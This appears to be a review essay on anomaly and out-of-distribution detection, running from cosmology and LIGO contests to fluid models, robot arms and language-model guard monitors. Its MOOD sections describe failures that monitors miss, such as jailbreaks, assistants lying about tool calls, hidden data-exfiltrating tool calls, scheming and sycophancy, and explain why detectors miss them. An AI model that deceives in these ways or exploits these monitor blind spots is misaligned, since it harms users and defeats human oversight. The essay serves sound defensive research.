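Phase 2 was due to accept entries until October 2026. In their second paper, Dai and colleagues call it ongoing and give no results. They will release a new test set, made from 82 further cosmological models, only after the phase ends. The organisers' baselines are therefore the firmest figures for how well these anomalies can be detected.

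AI agents have also tried to improve on them. *Beyond AI as Assistants* (Xu and Borrett, 2026) describes CMBEvolve, a program in which a language model proposes a detection method, writes the code, runs it and uses the score to decide what to change next. The score on the Phase 2 task rose over successive rounds. If that score comes from labelled anomalies, however, the program learns about them indirectly without ever seeing a label. Cosmologists looking for unknown physics in the real sky have no such score.

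To measure recall on their own computers, entrants have to create their own anomalies. Denario blurred ordinary maps slightly, to imitate a simulation that handles small scales differently. Its detector summarises each map in 417 numbers, reduces these to three, and looks for the cosmological and distortion parameters that make the three numbers most probable. The anomaly score is low if any allowed combination fits well. Because the method has five adjustable parameters and only three numbers to fit, it may give anomalous maps low scores in the same way as the neural network baseline.

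A later Denario paper, *A Multi-View Likelihood-Ratio Ensemble of Normalizing Flows for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), reports a much higher mean recall of 0.892, again on blurred maps. The automated reviewer Skepthical flagged that the test covered essentially one kind of anomaly. The paper also gave two different values for the strength of the blur and took its calibration maps from the evaluation set. Neither Denario result is comparable with the official baselines.

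### Three contests from the National Science Foundation

Weak lensing has peculiarities that other fields don't share, so it would be useful to know whether one detection method works across several sciences. The US National Science Foundation supported a set of contests that might have answered this. An early outline, *NSF HDR ML Anomaly Detection Challenge*, asked entrants to design a new foundation model, a general model that people can adapt to many tasks. *Building Machine Learning Challenges for Anomaly Detection in Science* (Campolongo, Chou et al., 2025) describes the three contests that resulted. The organisers chose problems that they thought the same set of algorithms could handle, and in which they could hide anomalies with no doubt about the right answer.

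The gravitational-wave contest used recordings from the two LIGO detectors, cut into windows of about 50 milliseconds. Entrants trained their models on ordinary noise, simulated black hole mergers and a generic kind of burst, then had to find other simulated signals that appeared consistently in both detectors. The organisers had removed glitches from the background data, which probably made the task easier than a real search, where glitches cause many of the false alarms.

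The butterfly contest used photographs of two species, *Heliconius erato* and *Heliconius melpomene*. The anomalies were hybrids, whose parents belong to different subspecies of the same species. According to A3D3, one of the institutes that ran the contests, the training set had about 2,200 images, all of *H. erato*. These images included the subspecies of *H. erato* and their most common hybrid. The test set added rarer hybrids, along with two subspecies of *H. melpomene* and their hybrid. These two subspecies have evolved to look like the *H. erato* subspecies that produce the common hybrid.

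A detector that only measured distance from the training images might flag every *H. melpomene*, because none was in the training set. But a purebred *H. melpomene* counted as ordinary, so flagging it was a false alarm. To do well, a detector had to identify what distinguishes hybrids from purebreds and apply that to a species it was not trained on. A similar problem arises for a chatbot monitor when harmless conversations arrive in a new language.

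Entrants in the sea-level contest received satellite maps of sea level in the North Atlantic and 20 years of measurements from 12 stations on the US East Coast, with labels for the days when the sea was abnormally high. They then had to use satellite maps from the next ten years to predict the days when each station would exceed its flood threshold. This task is closer to ordinary prediction from labelled examples than to a search for something unknown.

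Campolongo and colleagues require a detector to accept a fixed share of ordinary cases, 90% for gravitational waves and 95% for the other two contests, and score it by the share of anomalies it wrongly accepts. They call the ordinary cases "positive", so their "true positive rate" of 90% corresponds to a false positive rate of 10% in the usual terms. For sea level they also list the F1 score, which combines recall with the share of alarms that are right.

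These false positive rates are very lenient. LIGO data contain about 20 such windows a second, so a rate of 10% would mean about two false alarms a second. In the fourth observing run, astronomers allowed about one significant false alarm a month. A detector could win the contest and still be useless for a real search, because the score doesn't measure recall at the strict thresholds a search needs. The weak-lensing score is more demanding, since its highest false positive rate is 5%.

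NSF HDR (Harnessing the Data Revolution), the programme behind the contests, extended them to 31 January 2025, and more than 600 teams took part. The organisers recognised the winners at a workshop alongside a large AI conference, according to iHARP's *NSF HDR Machine Learning Challenge*. Campolongo and colleagues wrote their paper after the contests ended, but they don't give the winning scores or say whether any method did well in all three sciences.

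The contest format made it harder to test whether one method works across sciences. Entrants in the gravitational-wave and butterfly contests submitted a trained model, but Cohen's instructions for the sea-level contest required only a file of predictions. Each contest also had its own training data, so a team could specialise in one. A proper test would require running one method, with the same design choices, on all three datasets and reporting its recall at the same low false positive rates.

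A second round, the *Scientific-MOOD FAIR Challenge*, began in October 2025. It is unrelated to the MOOD benchmark for language models. Entrants predict the activity of monkeys' motor neurons, conditions that affect beetles, and coastal flooding, all in circumstances their models were not trained on. The emphasis has moved from flagging unfamiliar data to predicting accurately on it.

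## Weather and fluid models judged by input and prediction together

Physicists usually predict the weather or the flow of a fluid by solving differential equations, which is slow. A neural network can instead learn from examples to predict the result directly. *GraphCast* and similar weather models now match or beat the accuracy of conventional forecasts and take seconds instead of hours, according to *Scalable Uncertainty Quantification for Extreme Weather Forecasting via Empirical Neural Tangent Kernels* (2026), but their forecasts lack calibrated uncertainties. A network may also fail without warning in conditions nobody has seen before, even though the equations still hold there.

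A forecaster deciding whether to trust a prediction needs more than an OOD detector that measures how unusual the input is. A network can be right about an unusual input, as *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026) reports for record-breaking heat, and it can also be wrong about an input that looks ordinary.

### A likelihood for input and prediction

Raonić, Mishra and Lanthaler (2025), in *Towards a Certificate of Trust*, propose scoring the input x together with the model's prediction y_pred. Their method works as follows:

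1. Train the prediction model on pairs of inputs and correct outputs, such as the state of a fluid now and its state later.
2. Train a diffusion model on the same kind of pairs. A diffusion model learns to remove random noise from data, and in the process it learns how probability is distributed over them. The prediction model plays no part in this step.
3. Run the prediction model on a new input to get y_pred.
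4. Use the diffusion model to estimate log p(x, y_pred), the logarithm of the probability density for this input and this output occurring together.
5. Accept the prediction if the result is above a threshold, and flag it otherwise. The threshold is the median for a small sample of training inputs, minus 1.5 standard deviations.

For step 4, the diffusion model defines a smooth path from any data point z (here the input and prediction joined together) to a point z_T that looks like pure noise. The density of the noise is a known bell curve. The calculation starts from that density and corrects for how much the path stretches or squeezes the space around it:

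log p(z) = log p_T(z_T) − ∫ ½ σ_t² (∇·s) dt

Here σ_t is the noise level at time t, s is the gradient of the log density, and ∇·s is its divergence. The calculation takes 0.02 to 0.2 seconds per input on one graphics card. Unlike with an anomaly score, a high value means that the prediction is probably reliable.

The joint likelihood has two parts:

log p(x, y_pred) = log p(x) + log p(y_pred | x)

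The first part depends only on how common the input is, and the second on how plausible the prediction is for that input. Raonić and colleagues show why the second part matters, using a curve that varies slowly for negative x and oscillates rapidly for positive x. Their training set had about equal numbers of points on each side, so p(x) was the same for both. The prediction model learned the slow half but predicted roughly the average in the fast half. The diffusion model could not follow the fast oscillations either, and spread its probability over the whole range of y. Predictions in that half therefore got a low joint likelihood, which correctly indicated that they were unreliable.

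The researchers also derive an approximate bound on the error:

log(error) ≤ α log ε − log p(x, y_pred) + a small correction

where ε is the model's average error on data like its training data and α is a positive constant. The reasoning is that a model with a small average error can't often make large errors where data are plentiful, because they would raise the average. The bound assumes that the diffusion model estimates the density well, and it works in only one direction. A high likelihood implies a small error, but a low likelihood merely allows a large one, so some false alarms are to be expected.

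### Large errors on familiar flows

The most informative test used the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. Raonić and colleagues trained a model on 18,000 simulated flows with three kinds of starting conditions and tested it on six kinds. They give one randomly chosen example of each:

| Starting conditions | In the training set? | Error | Log-likelihood | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
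| Random (Brownian) | No | 0.012 | 5.59 | Accepted |
| Shear layer | Yes | 0.019 | 5.48 | Accepted |
| Squares of constant rotation | No | 0.020 | 5.51 | Accepted |
| Gaussian vortices | Yes | 0.037 | 5.47 | Accepted |
| Sine waves with weaker fine detail | No | 0.078 | 5.26 | Flagged |
| Sine waves | Yes | 0.451 | 4.99 | Flagged |

The model did well on two kinds of flow it had never seen. It did worst on sine-wave flows, which were in its training set, because they need far more training examples than it had. A perfect OOD detector would therefore have rejected the good predictions on the two new kinds of flow and accepted the poor ones on sine-wave flows.

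A result counted as correct if the method flagged a large error or accepted a small one, where a large error was one above the 95th percentile for a sample of training inputs. Over the whole test, the joint likelihood of input and prediction was correct 94.7% of the time. The likelihood of the input alone, which was highest for the sine-wave flows, was correct 40.4% of the time. Four other scores based on diffusion models also improved when they included the prediction, from about 49% to 79%, so the benefit doesn't depend on one formula.

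The researchers calculated the threshold without the sine-wave flows, even though these were in the training set, and this probably helped the method. Including them would probably have lowered the threshold and let through more bad predictions. A developer could also leave out such data, since errors on training data are known.

The method also did well on most of the other datasets:

| Task | Correct results | Area under the ROC curve |
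|---|---|---|
| Wave equation | 85.5% | 0.936 |
| Fluid flow, trained on three kinds | 94.7% | 0.992 |
| Fluid flow, trained on one kind | 99.4% | 0.999 |
| Humidity forecast | 95.6% | 0.992 |
| Brain tumour segmentation | 74.3% | 0.808 |

In the wave test, the method accepted predictions with large errors for 4.0% of all inputs and flagged predictions with small errors for 10.5%. Raonić and colleagues call the first figure a false positive rate, but it is a rate of missed errors.

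The humidity test used a model trained on satellite data from South America to forecast 12 hours ahead. The method accepted most forecasts for South America, but flagged most for Australia and Oceania and all for Africa and Asia. This is weaker evidence than the fluid test because the unfamiliar regions were also the ones with large errors, so a detector that only recognised unfamiliar regions might have done just as well.

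### Where the joint score fails

The brain tumour model marks the tumour in each slice of an MRI scan. Raonić and colleagues trained it on 190 scans of fast-growing tumours, then tested it on similar scans, a different type of MRI, slower-growing tumours and side views. Some predictions were completely wrong, such as an empty mask for a slice that contained a tumour. The score flagged 74% of these. A stricter threshold flagged 83% but reduced the overall share of correct results from 74% to 66%.

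The score was also unreliable until the researchers replaced the background of the training scans with random noise. Without this step, many of the predictions with the highest likelihoods missed the tumour entirely, probably because most pixels in a correct mask are tumour-free. With an image classifier, the joint likelihood was generally higher for house numbers than for everyday objects, the same reversal as in earlier generative models. Adding noise to the predicted labels removed the reversal, but the two sets of scores still overlapped.

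Likelihoods can't be compared between prediction models either. In the wave test, one type of network had higher likelihoods than two others but also larger errors. An operator who replaced a model would therefore need to set a new threshold.

The wave test used only 32 training inputs to set the threshold. If scores followed a bell curve, a threshold 1.5 standard deviations below the median would flag about 7% of ordinary inputs, and a conformal threshold based on so few inputs could not bring that rate below 3%. These rates may suit a forecaster who can rerun a flagged case with a conventional simulation, but they are far too high for a chatbot whose alarms go to human reviewers. Error would also be harder to define for a chatbot, since most requests have no single correct response.

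### Judging monitors by the errors they catch

Raonić and colleagues describe their method as OOD detection, but their tests reward it for finding large errors. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, had already argued that monitors should have this aim. They define a model's scope as the set of inputs for which its output is correct:

D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

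where f(x) is the model's output and Ω(x) is the right answer. Out-of-model-scope detection means flagging inputs outside this set. The set depends on the model, so retraining a model can change which inputs its monitor should flag.

Guérin and colleagues tested how well the novelty of an image predicts a network's errors. They paired each of three image collections with nine unusual ones: three with new classes of object, three with changes such as blur, and three with small alterations designed to fool a classifier. They tested two networks on each pairing, for 54 tests in total. Because they knew which images were unusual, they could simulate a perfect OOD detector. When the unusual images showed new classes, every one of them caused an error, but the detector still missed more than 7% of the errors in most tests because the networks also misclassified some ordinary images. With altered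 images, it missed a larger share of the errors and rejected many images that the networks had classified correctly.

The share of errors an OOD detector misses depends on how common unusual inputs are. Suppose 1% of a classifier's inputs belong to new classes and it gets 5% of the others wrong. In 10,000 inputs, it makes 100 errors on new classes and 495 on familiar ones, so a perfect OOD detector would miss 83% of the classifier's errors.

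Which monitor looks best also depends on whether the aim is to catch errors or to find unusual inputs. Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors. One of them, Outside-the-Box, accepts an input only if its activations fall within ranges found in the training data. It caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out at finding unusual images. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) likewise notes that methods tuned for OOD detection are generally not the best at detecting wrong predictions.

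Most OOD detectors can be used to detect model errors without modification. Guérin and colleagues also suggest that, before fitting the monitor, developers remove training examples that the model gets wrong. This raised Outside-the-Box's average recall for errors from 75% to 77%, and about 68% of its alarms were still correct. They recommend including unusual inputs in tests of error detection, but *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) describes testing on ordinary and unusual inputs together as still under-explored.

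Guérin has since co-written *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026), which treats the two aims as complementary. It puts three monitors in sequence around a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. One checks that the aircraft's position and angle are within limits set by the engineers. Another compares image properties such as brightness with the training data, and the last looks for signs of error in the network's activations. Under this scheme, the Mahalanobis distance on activations counts as an error monitor, because strange activations may come either from a strange input or from an error by the network on an ordinary one.

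### Doubt, distance and novelty

Guérin and colleagues object to making novelty the target of detection. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* argues that the usual methods can't reliably detect novelty anyway, because they rely on classifiers that were never trained to distinguish new inputs from familiar ones.

In one example, the researchers trained a network to recognise airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy. They then showed it dogs and tried to detect them by the Mahalanobis distance of their activations from those of the training images. The area under the ROC curve was 0.537, barely better than chance, because the activations for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats. To recognise cats, the network only had to learn features that separate them from vehicles, such as fur, which dogs also have. Methods of this kind measure distance from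 the training activations, which can be small even for a new kind of input.

Methods that use uncertainty to detect novelty can also flag familiar inputs whose labels are ambiguous. A classifier may give similar probabilities to several labels for a photograph that contains several objects, even though such photographs are common in its training set. Classifiers were also as confident about images of striped textures, a class absent from their training data, as about ordinary images. Across 14 models, thresholds that accepted 95% of ordinary images also accepted more than 60% of unusual ones on average.

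Larger models and more data reduce these problems only slowly. To find the limit of detection for one large model pre-trained on internet-scale data, the researchers trained a classifier on its activations for both ordinary and unusual images. The area under the ROC curve was still below 0.95, where 1 is perfect, even though the classifier had trained on unusual images that a real detector would not have. More data can make some methods worse. Bayesian methods measure uncertainty about a model's parameters, which shrinks as ordinary data accumulate, even though new kinds of input can still arrive.

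Adding an "other" class helps only if its examples resemble the new inputs that appear later. Researchers trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "other". It correctly classified bottles and cans as "other" but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which were closer to its ordinary classes. Generative models don't need class labels but have their own mathematical limits.

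An operator may not need to detect every novel input, only those that lead to errors. *MOOD* (Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng, 2026) provides some support for this. The benchmark (which shares its name with a language-model benchmark) tests 15 detectors on networks that predict the properties of materials. The best detector had an average area under the ROC curve of only 0.531. But in 111 of the 264 tests, the networks did at least as well on unusual materials as on ordinary ones, so detecting the unusual ones would have done little to prevent errors. In the other 153, detectors based on distance or density tended to work better when the gap in error between unusual and ordinary materials was larger. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) found that generative detectors protected models of brain-wave recordings against failure in two clinical tasks, but standard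 classifier-based detectors did not.

The reply has limits. Yu and colleagues' detectors closed at most 37% of the gap between discarding predictions at random and discarding the worst ones first. In 16 tests of models that predict patients' survival, *CURE-OOD* (2026) found almost no relation between how easily a detector spotted a shift and how much the shift reduced accuracy. For one detector, the rank correlation was 0.05. The reply also doesn't help with the dogs, because the network is bound to mislabel every dog and the distance score misses most of those errors too.

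### Harmless and dangerous novelty in robots

In control tasks, an unusual situation may be harmless, and an alarm about a dangerous one is useless if it comes too late. Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024) studied both problems in *Can you trust your Agent?*, using a simulated robot arm trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) to pick up a box and move it to a target. They ran 100 episodes under normal conditions and 100 with each of five disturbances, and counted an episode as dangerous if the box fell more than 10 centimetres.

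| Condition | Successful episodes | Dangerous episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 99 | 0 |
| Box twice as large in each dimension | 14 | 52 |
| Box 20 times as heavy | 82 | 30 |
| Sphere instead of a box | 56 | 36 |
| Box near the edge of the table | 89 | 12 |
| Moving box | 44 | 68 |

No dangerous fall occurred in 302 of the 500 disturbed episodes. At least 12 of the heavy-box episodes succeeded but were still dangerous.

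Haider and colleagues tested three detectors, which compared the robot's state with training data or with a prediction of what should happen next. All three had an average area under the ROC curve of about 0.9 for telling disturbed episodes from normal ones. To find the last moment at which an alarm could have helped, the researchers then replayed each dangerous episode, stopping the robot earlier each time until the box no longer fell. Stopping the robot could have prevented 151 of the 198 dangerous episodes, with an average warning of 10 to 20 time steps, depending on the disturbance.

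The detectors had an average recall of 52% to 65% and a false positive rate of 81% to 85% when judged by whether they gave an alarm in time. The researchers had set the thresholds to accept 99% of normal data. Many of the false positives were probably correct detections of disturbances that turned out to be harmless, much as a language-model monitor might flag an unusual but harmless conversation. Recall was especially low for the heavy box, at 10% to 43%. The detectors had no measurement of its weight, so nothing looked unusual until the robot began to move it.

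*VLA-Scope* (Zhu, Liu and Liu, 2026) separates detecting a disturbance from predicting failure in a model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. Of 1,400 simulated runs with changes to things like the lighting, camera angle or instructions, 751 succeeded and 649 failed. One classifier uses the first image and the instruction to detect a change. If it detects one, a second classifier uses the robot's movements and the model's activations to estimate the risk of failure as the run continues. After 60 actions, the area under the ROC curve for predicting failure was 0.85.

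This is a useful improvement, but both classifiers need labelled examples. Zhu and colleagues tested them on new tasks with the same seven kinds of change used in training, so the results don't show how well the method would handle a new kind of change. The first classifier also missed about 15% of the changed inputs at its chosen threshold. In use, runs on those inputs would get no estimate of risk, and neither would a run that began normally and went wrong later.

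## Novelty detectors beside language-model safety classifiers in the MOOD benchmark

Researchers who want to test a robot on something new can give it a heavier box. Finding something new for a language model is much harder, because it has learned from much of the text on the internet. Guard models have also learned from large collections of harmful conversations. To test one on new failures, researchers would first have to discover several, and developers would probably then add them to the next model's training data.

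Feng and colleagues avoid this problem in their benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution). They train their own monitors on a restricted set of conversations, then test them on seven known kinds of failure that they left out of the training data. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) uses a similar method for classifiers of malicious prompts, holding out each of 18 datasets in turn.

### Failures left out of the training set

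The guard models in MOOD are trained on 85,164 conversations. The researchers took users' prompts from an existing collection and had a language model write replies with a chosen degree of harmful intent. A second model then scored how harmful each reply actually was, and the researchers used these scores to divide the conversations into safe and unsafe.

Four of the seven unseen failures involve unusual prompts:

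- **Jailbreaks** are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training, for example by putting a harmful request in a simple cipher.
- **Missing tools** are conversations in which the assistant lies about a function call, as in the earlier example of the to-do list.
- **Hidden tool calls** are ones that nobody asked for and that the assistant doesn't mention, such as emailing a user's data to a stranger.
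- **Insecure code** is a program with a security hole.

The other three sets have ordinary prompts but unusual replies. In the scheming set, the assistant's private notes contain a plan to harm the user without being caught. In another, it flatters the user extravagantly. In the third, it subtly steers the user into harmful behaviour, which the benchmark calls "controlling".

A pretrained language model has probably read about all of these failures. Feng and colleagues argue that this matters little, because models learn what counts as safe mostly in post-training, when developers teach them how to behave. They also had a language model check the guard models' training conversations for the defining feature of each failure. It found matches in 7.8% of the conversations for controlling and in fewer than 3% for every other failure. The researchers attribute most of the matches to the checking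 model's mistakes. But the guard model later caught most of the controlling conversations, so that failure may not have been very new to it.

### The detectors and the rule for combining them

The guard model is a pretrained language model that the researchers fine-tuned to estimate the probability that a conversation is unsafe. They compared it with four other kinds of detector:

- **Ensemble.** Five guard models score each conversation, and the highest score counts. If the models disagree about unfamiliar conversations, at least one of them may give a high score.
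- **Perplexity.** A language model learns to predict the safe training conversations, and its perplexity on a new conversation is the anomaly score.
- **Mahalanobis distance.** The score is the distance between the guard model's activations for a new conversation and their mean for safe ones.
- **Instruction-tuned model.** A model trained to follow general instructions reads a set of written principles and rates how well the conversation follows them, from 0 to 100. A second prompt asks how certain it is.

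*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) also uses the Mahalanobis distance, but with separate means for safe and unsafe training prompts. It takes the distance to the nearer mean, so a familiar kind of harmful prompt doesn't count as novel.

In MOOD, an OOD detector supplements the guard model through a weighted sum:

S_combined = S_guard + λ S_OOD

The weight λ is needed partly because the scores have different scales. Mahalanobis distances typically range from 50 to 100, while the guard model's scores are much smaller. The researchers choose the largest λ that doesn't reduce recall for the familiar kind of unsafe conversation at a false positive rate of 1%. This gives the OOD detector as much influence as possible without missing harmful conversations that the guard model already catches.

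Choosing the λ that worked best on the seven unseen failures could have raised recall, but the result would have been misleading because developers have no examples of unforeseen failures to tune on.

Feng and colleagues want to flag a conversation if it looks either unsafe or unfamiliar. A weighted sum can miss an unfamiliar conversation, because a very low score from the guard model can cancel a high score from the OOD detector.

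### Recall on the unseen failures

The main results are for monitors built on Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google with 9 billion parameters. The table gives recall at a 1% false positive rate on safe conversations like those in the training set.

| Failure | Guard model | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
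| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Average | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |

Adding both OOD detectors raises average recall from 38.8% to 45.7%. These averages include the familiar unsafe conversations in the second-to-last row. For the seven unseen failures alone, average recall rises from 31.3% to 39.2%.

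Jailbreaks account for much of the gain. Deception about tools and insecure code remain almost undetected, and adding perplexity to the combination of the guard model and Mahalanobis distance makes detection of these failures worse. The highest recall by any method on these failures was 14.7%, which the instruction-tuned model achieved on hidden tool calls.

That model did poorly, with an average recall of 18.2%. It occasionally gave very low ratings to ordinary safe conversations, so keeping false positives to 1% required an extreme threshold. When the researchers tried five other base models, the ratings detected nothing. The model's estimate of its own certainty was more useful as a supplement to the guard model, raising the guard model's average recall to 41.2%.

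The benefit of OOD detection also depends on how many false alarms an operator can accept. At a false positive rate of 2%, adding both detectors raises average recall from 44.1% to 50.2%. At 0.5%, adding them raises it only from 33.7% to 35.5%. Because harmful conversations are rare, an operator would probably need an even lower rate, but MOOD's 2,160 safe conversations are too few to test rates much below 0.05%.

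### A few strange tokens in a long conversation

Perplexity detects sycophancy well and deception about tools badly because it is averaged over a whole conversation. An extremely sycophantic reply is flattering throughout, so many of its tokens are unexpected. When an assistant lies about a failed function call, only a few tokens are unusual, and they have little effect on the average.

Suppose ordinary tokens have an average negative log-probability of 2, and a conversation contains ten surprising tokens with a value of 8 each. In a conversation of 50 tokens, these raise the average to 3.2 and the perplexity from 7.4 to 24.5. In a conversation of 500 tokens, they raise the average only to 2.12 and the perplexity to 8.3, which could easily be within the normal range.

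Averaging activations causes a similar problem. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two tokens, each described by two numbers. The tokens are near (1, 1) and (−1, −1) in ordinary texts, and near (−1, 1) and (1, −1) in unusual ones. The average is near (0, 0) in both cases, so no detector that uses only the average can tell them apart.

They address this by learning which tokens to give more weight. On a news summarisation model, with the threshold set to accept 95% of ordinary texts, this method missed 4.7% of unusual inputs, compared with 27.8% for the best earlier method. The improvement was smaller on a translation model, where the share missed fell from 77.1% to 70.4%.

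The MOOD results also suggest that averaging activations over tokens makes detection worse. The guard model combined with Mahalanobis distance had an average recall of 39.3% when the researchers averaged the guard model's activations over all tokens, and 44.8% when they used only the last token. The last token is useful because the guard model produces its classification there, and because only its activations can reflect the entire conversation.

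Even so, the activations don't separate every new failure from familiar data. In a guard model based on Qwen2.5 32B, a larger open model from Alibaba, activations for familiar conversations lay mostly along one line, with safe conversations towards one end and unsafe conversations towards the other. Sycophantic and controlling replies fell along the same line, so the Mahalanobis distance added relatively little. Feng and colleagues suggest that the network discards distinctions it didn't need in training, much as the classifier in the previous section failed to separate dogs from cats.

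Tool-use deception and insecure code lay farther from the line, and recall for them rose by the largest proportion, though from almost nothing. For insecure code, recall rose from zero to 3.2%. The guard model probably rated this code as so safe that the distance could rarely outweigh its score.

### Monitors that make the same mistakes

The ensemble of five guard models had an average recall of 37.1%, slightly below the 38.8% of a single guard model. Feng and colleagues found that the five gave highly correlated scores, so they behaved much like one model. All five started from the same pretrained model and were trained on the same conversations.

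Researchers who use language models to judge other models' answers have measured how much such correlations matter. If n judges make errors with an average pairwise correlation ρ, their combined evidence is worth about

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent votes. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labelling for online shops, measured an average correlation of 0.36 among 21 judges. They were worth only 2.6 votes. As n increases, n_eff approaches 1/ρ, so even an unlimited number of judges with this correlation would be worth fewer than three. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) likewise shows that adding judges can't increase independent evidence without limit while their errors remain positively correlated.

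Using models from different developers helps somewhat. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation was 0.53 within a family of models and 0.34 between families. At 0.53, five judges would be equivalent to 1.6 independent votes. But *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges from seven families were equivalent to only 2.0 to 2.5. More accurate models may not solve the problem, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that their errors are more strongly correlated. These studies concern votes on answers, whereas MOOD takes the highest of five safety scores, but in both cases extra models help only if they make different mistakes.

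A second monitor is a weaker check than LIGO's second detector, which rarely has a glitch at the same moment as the first. Two guard models that read the same conversation may both misjudge it for the same reason, and comparing their answers won't necessarily expose the error. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that when models consistently share an error, there is no contradiction between their answers to find.

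### Harmless conversations in Swahili

Feng and colleagues machine-translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili to measure how often the monitors flag conversations that are unfamiliar but harmless. They kept the thresholds that flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations.

| Monitor | Harmless Swahili conversations flagged |
|---|---|
| Guard model | 0.0% |
| Guard model with perplexity | 10.9% |
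| Guard model with Mahalanobis | 98.4% |
| Guard model with both | 97.8% |
| Guard model with Mahalanobis, after adding 20 Swahili examples | 7.6% |

The Mahalanobis distance made the monitor flag nearly everything in Swahili. If a chatbot received a million harmless conversations a day and 1% were in Swahili, the monitor would flag about 9,840 of the 10,000 Swahili conversations, roughly as many as it would flag among the other 990,000.

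Adding 20 safe Swahili conversations to the data used to compute the distance reduced the figure to 7.6%, while average recall stayed at 44.8%. The new examples add Swahili to the normal variation among conversations, so the covariance matrix gives that difference less weight. Feng and colleagues conclude that developers can easily remove such false positives once they have checked that the conversations are harmless. They also argue that some extra false alarms may be worth accepting to catch a catastrophic failure.

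The experiment shows that the correction needs little data. But the researchers already knew which kind of harmless conversation was causing the false alarms, and that all 20 examples were safe. An operator would first have to receive many false alarms, then read enough of the conversations to find the cause. The same would happen with the next language, and perhaps with a new programming tool or style of role-play. Even after the correction, the monitor flagged Swahili conversations more than seven times as often as familiar ones.

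The correction may also make harmful Swahili conversations look less unusual, leaving the guard model to catch them. MOOD includes no harmful Swahili conversations, so it can't test whether the guard model would. The guard model flags none of the harmless ones, but this may be either because it can tell safe Swahili conversations from harmful ones or because it fails to flag harmful ones too.

### More varied training data and larger models

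Developers could instead train the guard model on more kinds of failure and hope that it generalises to new ones. To test this, Feng and colleagues added six of the seven failures to the training data and measured recall on the seventh.

A guard model trained with six of the failures might do well on the seventh only because the seventh resembles one of those six. The researchers therefore also trained six separate guard models, each with just one of the six failures added to its training data, and counted a conversation as caught if any of them flagged it. If the single model trained with all six failures does better than these six models together, the variety in its training data must have helped.

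With Gemma 2 9B, the single model had clearly higher recall for scheming (81.6% compared with 58.4%) and hidden tool calls (40.7% compared with 23.5%). For the other five failures, it was between 2 percentage points better and 7 points worse. The researchers conclude that varied data helps with some failures but isn't reliable enough to depend on.

The test may underestimate the value of variety. Each of the six separate models had its own threshold at a false positive rate of 1%, so together they could flag up to 6% of safe conversations, while the single model could flag only 1%.

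Guard models trained on varied data also had higher recall than the original guard model with both OOD detectors, averaging 51.8% on the held-out failure across the seven tests, compared with 39.2%. Part of that advantage comes from the resemblance between the two kinds of tool-use deception. Excluding those two kinds, the lead is smaller, at 58.3% to 54.3%. The experiment didn't add OOD detectors to the guard models trained on varied data, so it is unclear how much the detectors would improve a commercial guard model, which has already learned from many kinds of failure.

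Larger guard models did better too. The table gives average recall, again including familiar unsafe conversations.

| Base model | Guard model alone | With both OOD detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 29.3% | 36.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32.0% | 38.8% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 36.0% | 43.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 29.5% | 34.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 38.8% | 45.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 40.4% | 40.8% |

With both OOD detectors, the smallest Qwen model slightly outperformed a guard model about 20 times its size. This could save an operator a lot of computing, even though perplexity requires running a second small model. Feng and colleagues expect the improvement with size to continue in larger production systems. The Gemma results make that expectation less certain, because recall with both detectors fell from the 9B to the 27B model. The researchers suspect the largest model needed different training settings, since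 they used the same ones for every size.

### A detector that learns only from safe text

Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, dispense with the guard model and treat any prompt that is unlike safe ones as a possible threat. Their detector, T3, works as follows:

1. Use three existing models to turn each prompt into embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings.
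2. Draw a ball around each safe reference prompt, just large enough to contain its k nearest neighbours. Record whether the new prompt falls inside any of these balls, and how many contain it.
3. Draw a ball around the new prompt, large enough to contain its k nearest neighbours among the other prompts under test. Record whether it contains any reference prompts, and what share of them.
4. Combine the four measurements from each embedding into a list of 12 numbers. Give the prompt a high anomaly score if these numbers would be improbable for a safe prompt.

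T3 needs no harmful examples, and about 1,000 safe ones are enough for it to work well on most of the tests. It can also check a reply while a language model is still writing it. Checking every 20 tokens added between 1.5% and 6% to the running time.

The paper's main result is a large reduction in false positives at 95% recall. On OffensEval, a collection of offensive social media posts, Ganguly and colleagues report a false positive rate of 2.0% for T3, compared with 75.2% for the guard model DuoGuard and 51.7% for Perspective API, a commercial service. T3 did less well on harmful requests and jailbreaks. Its better version had a rate of 15.8% on one such set and between 45% and 81% on the other five.

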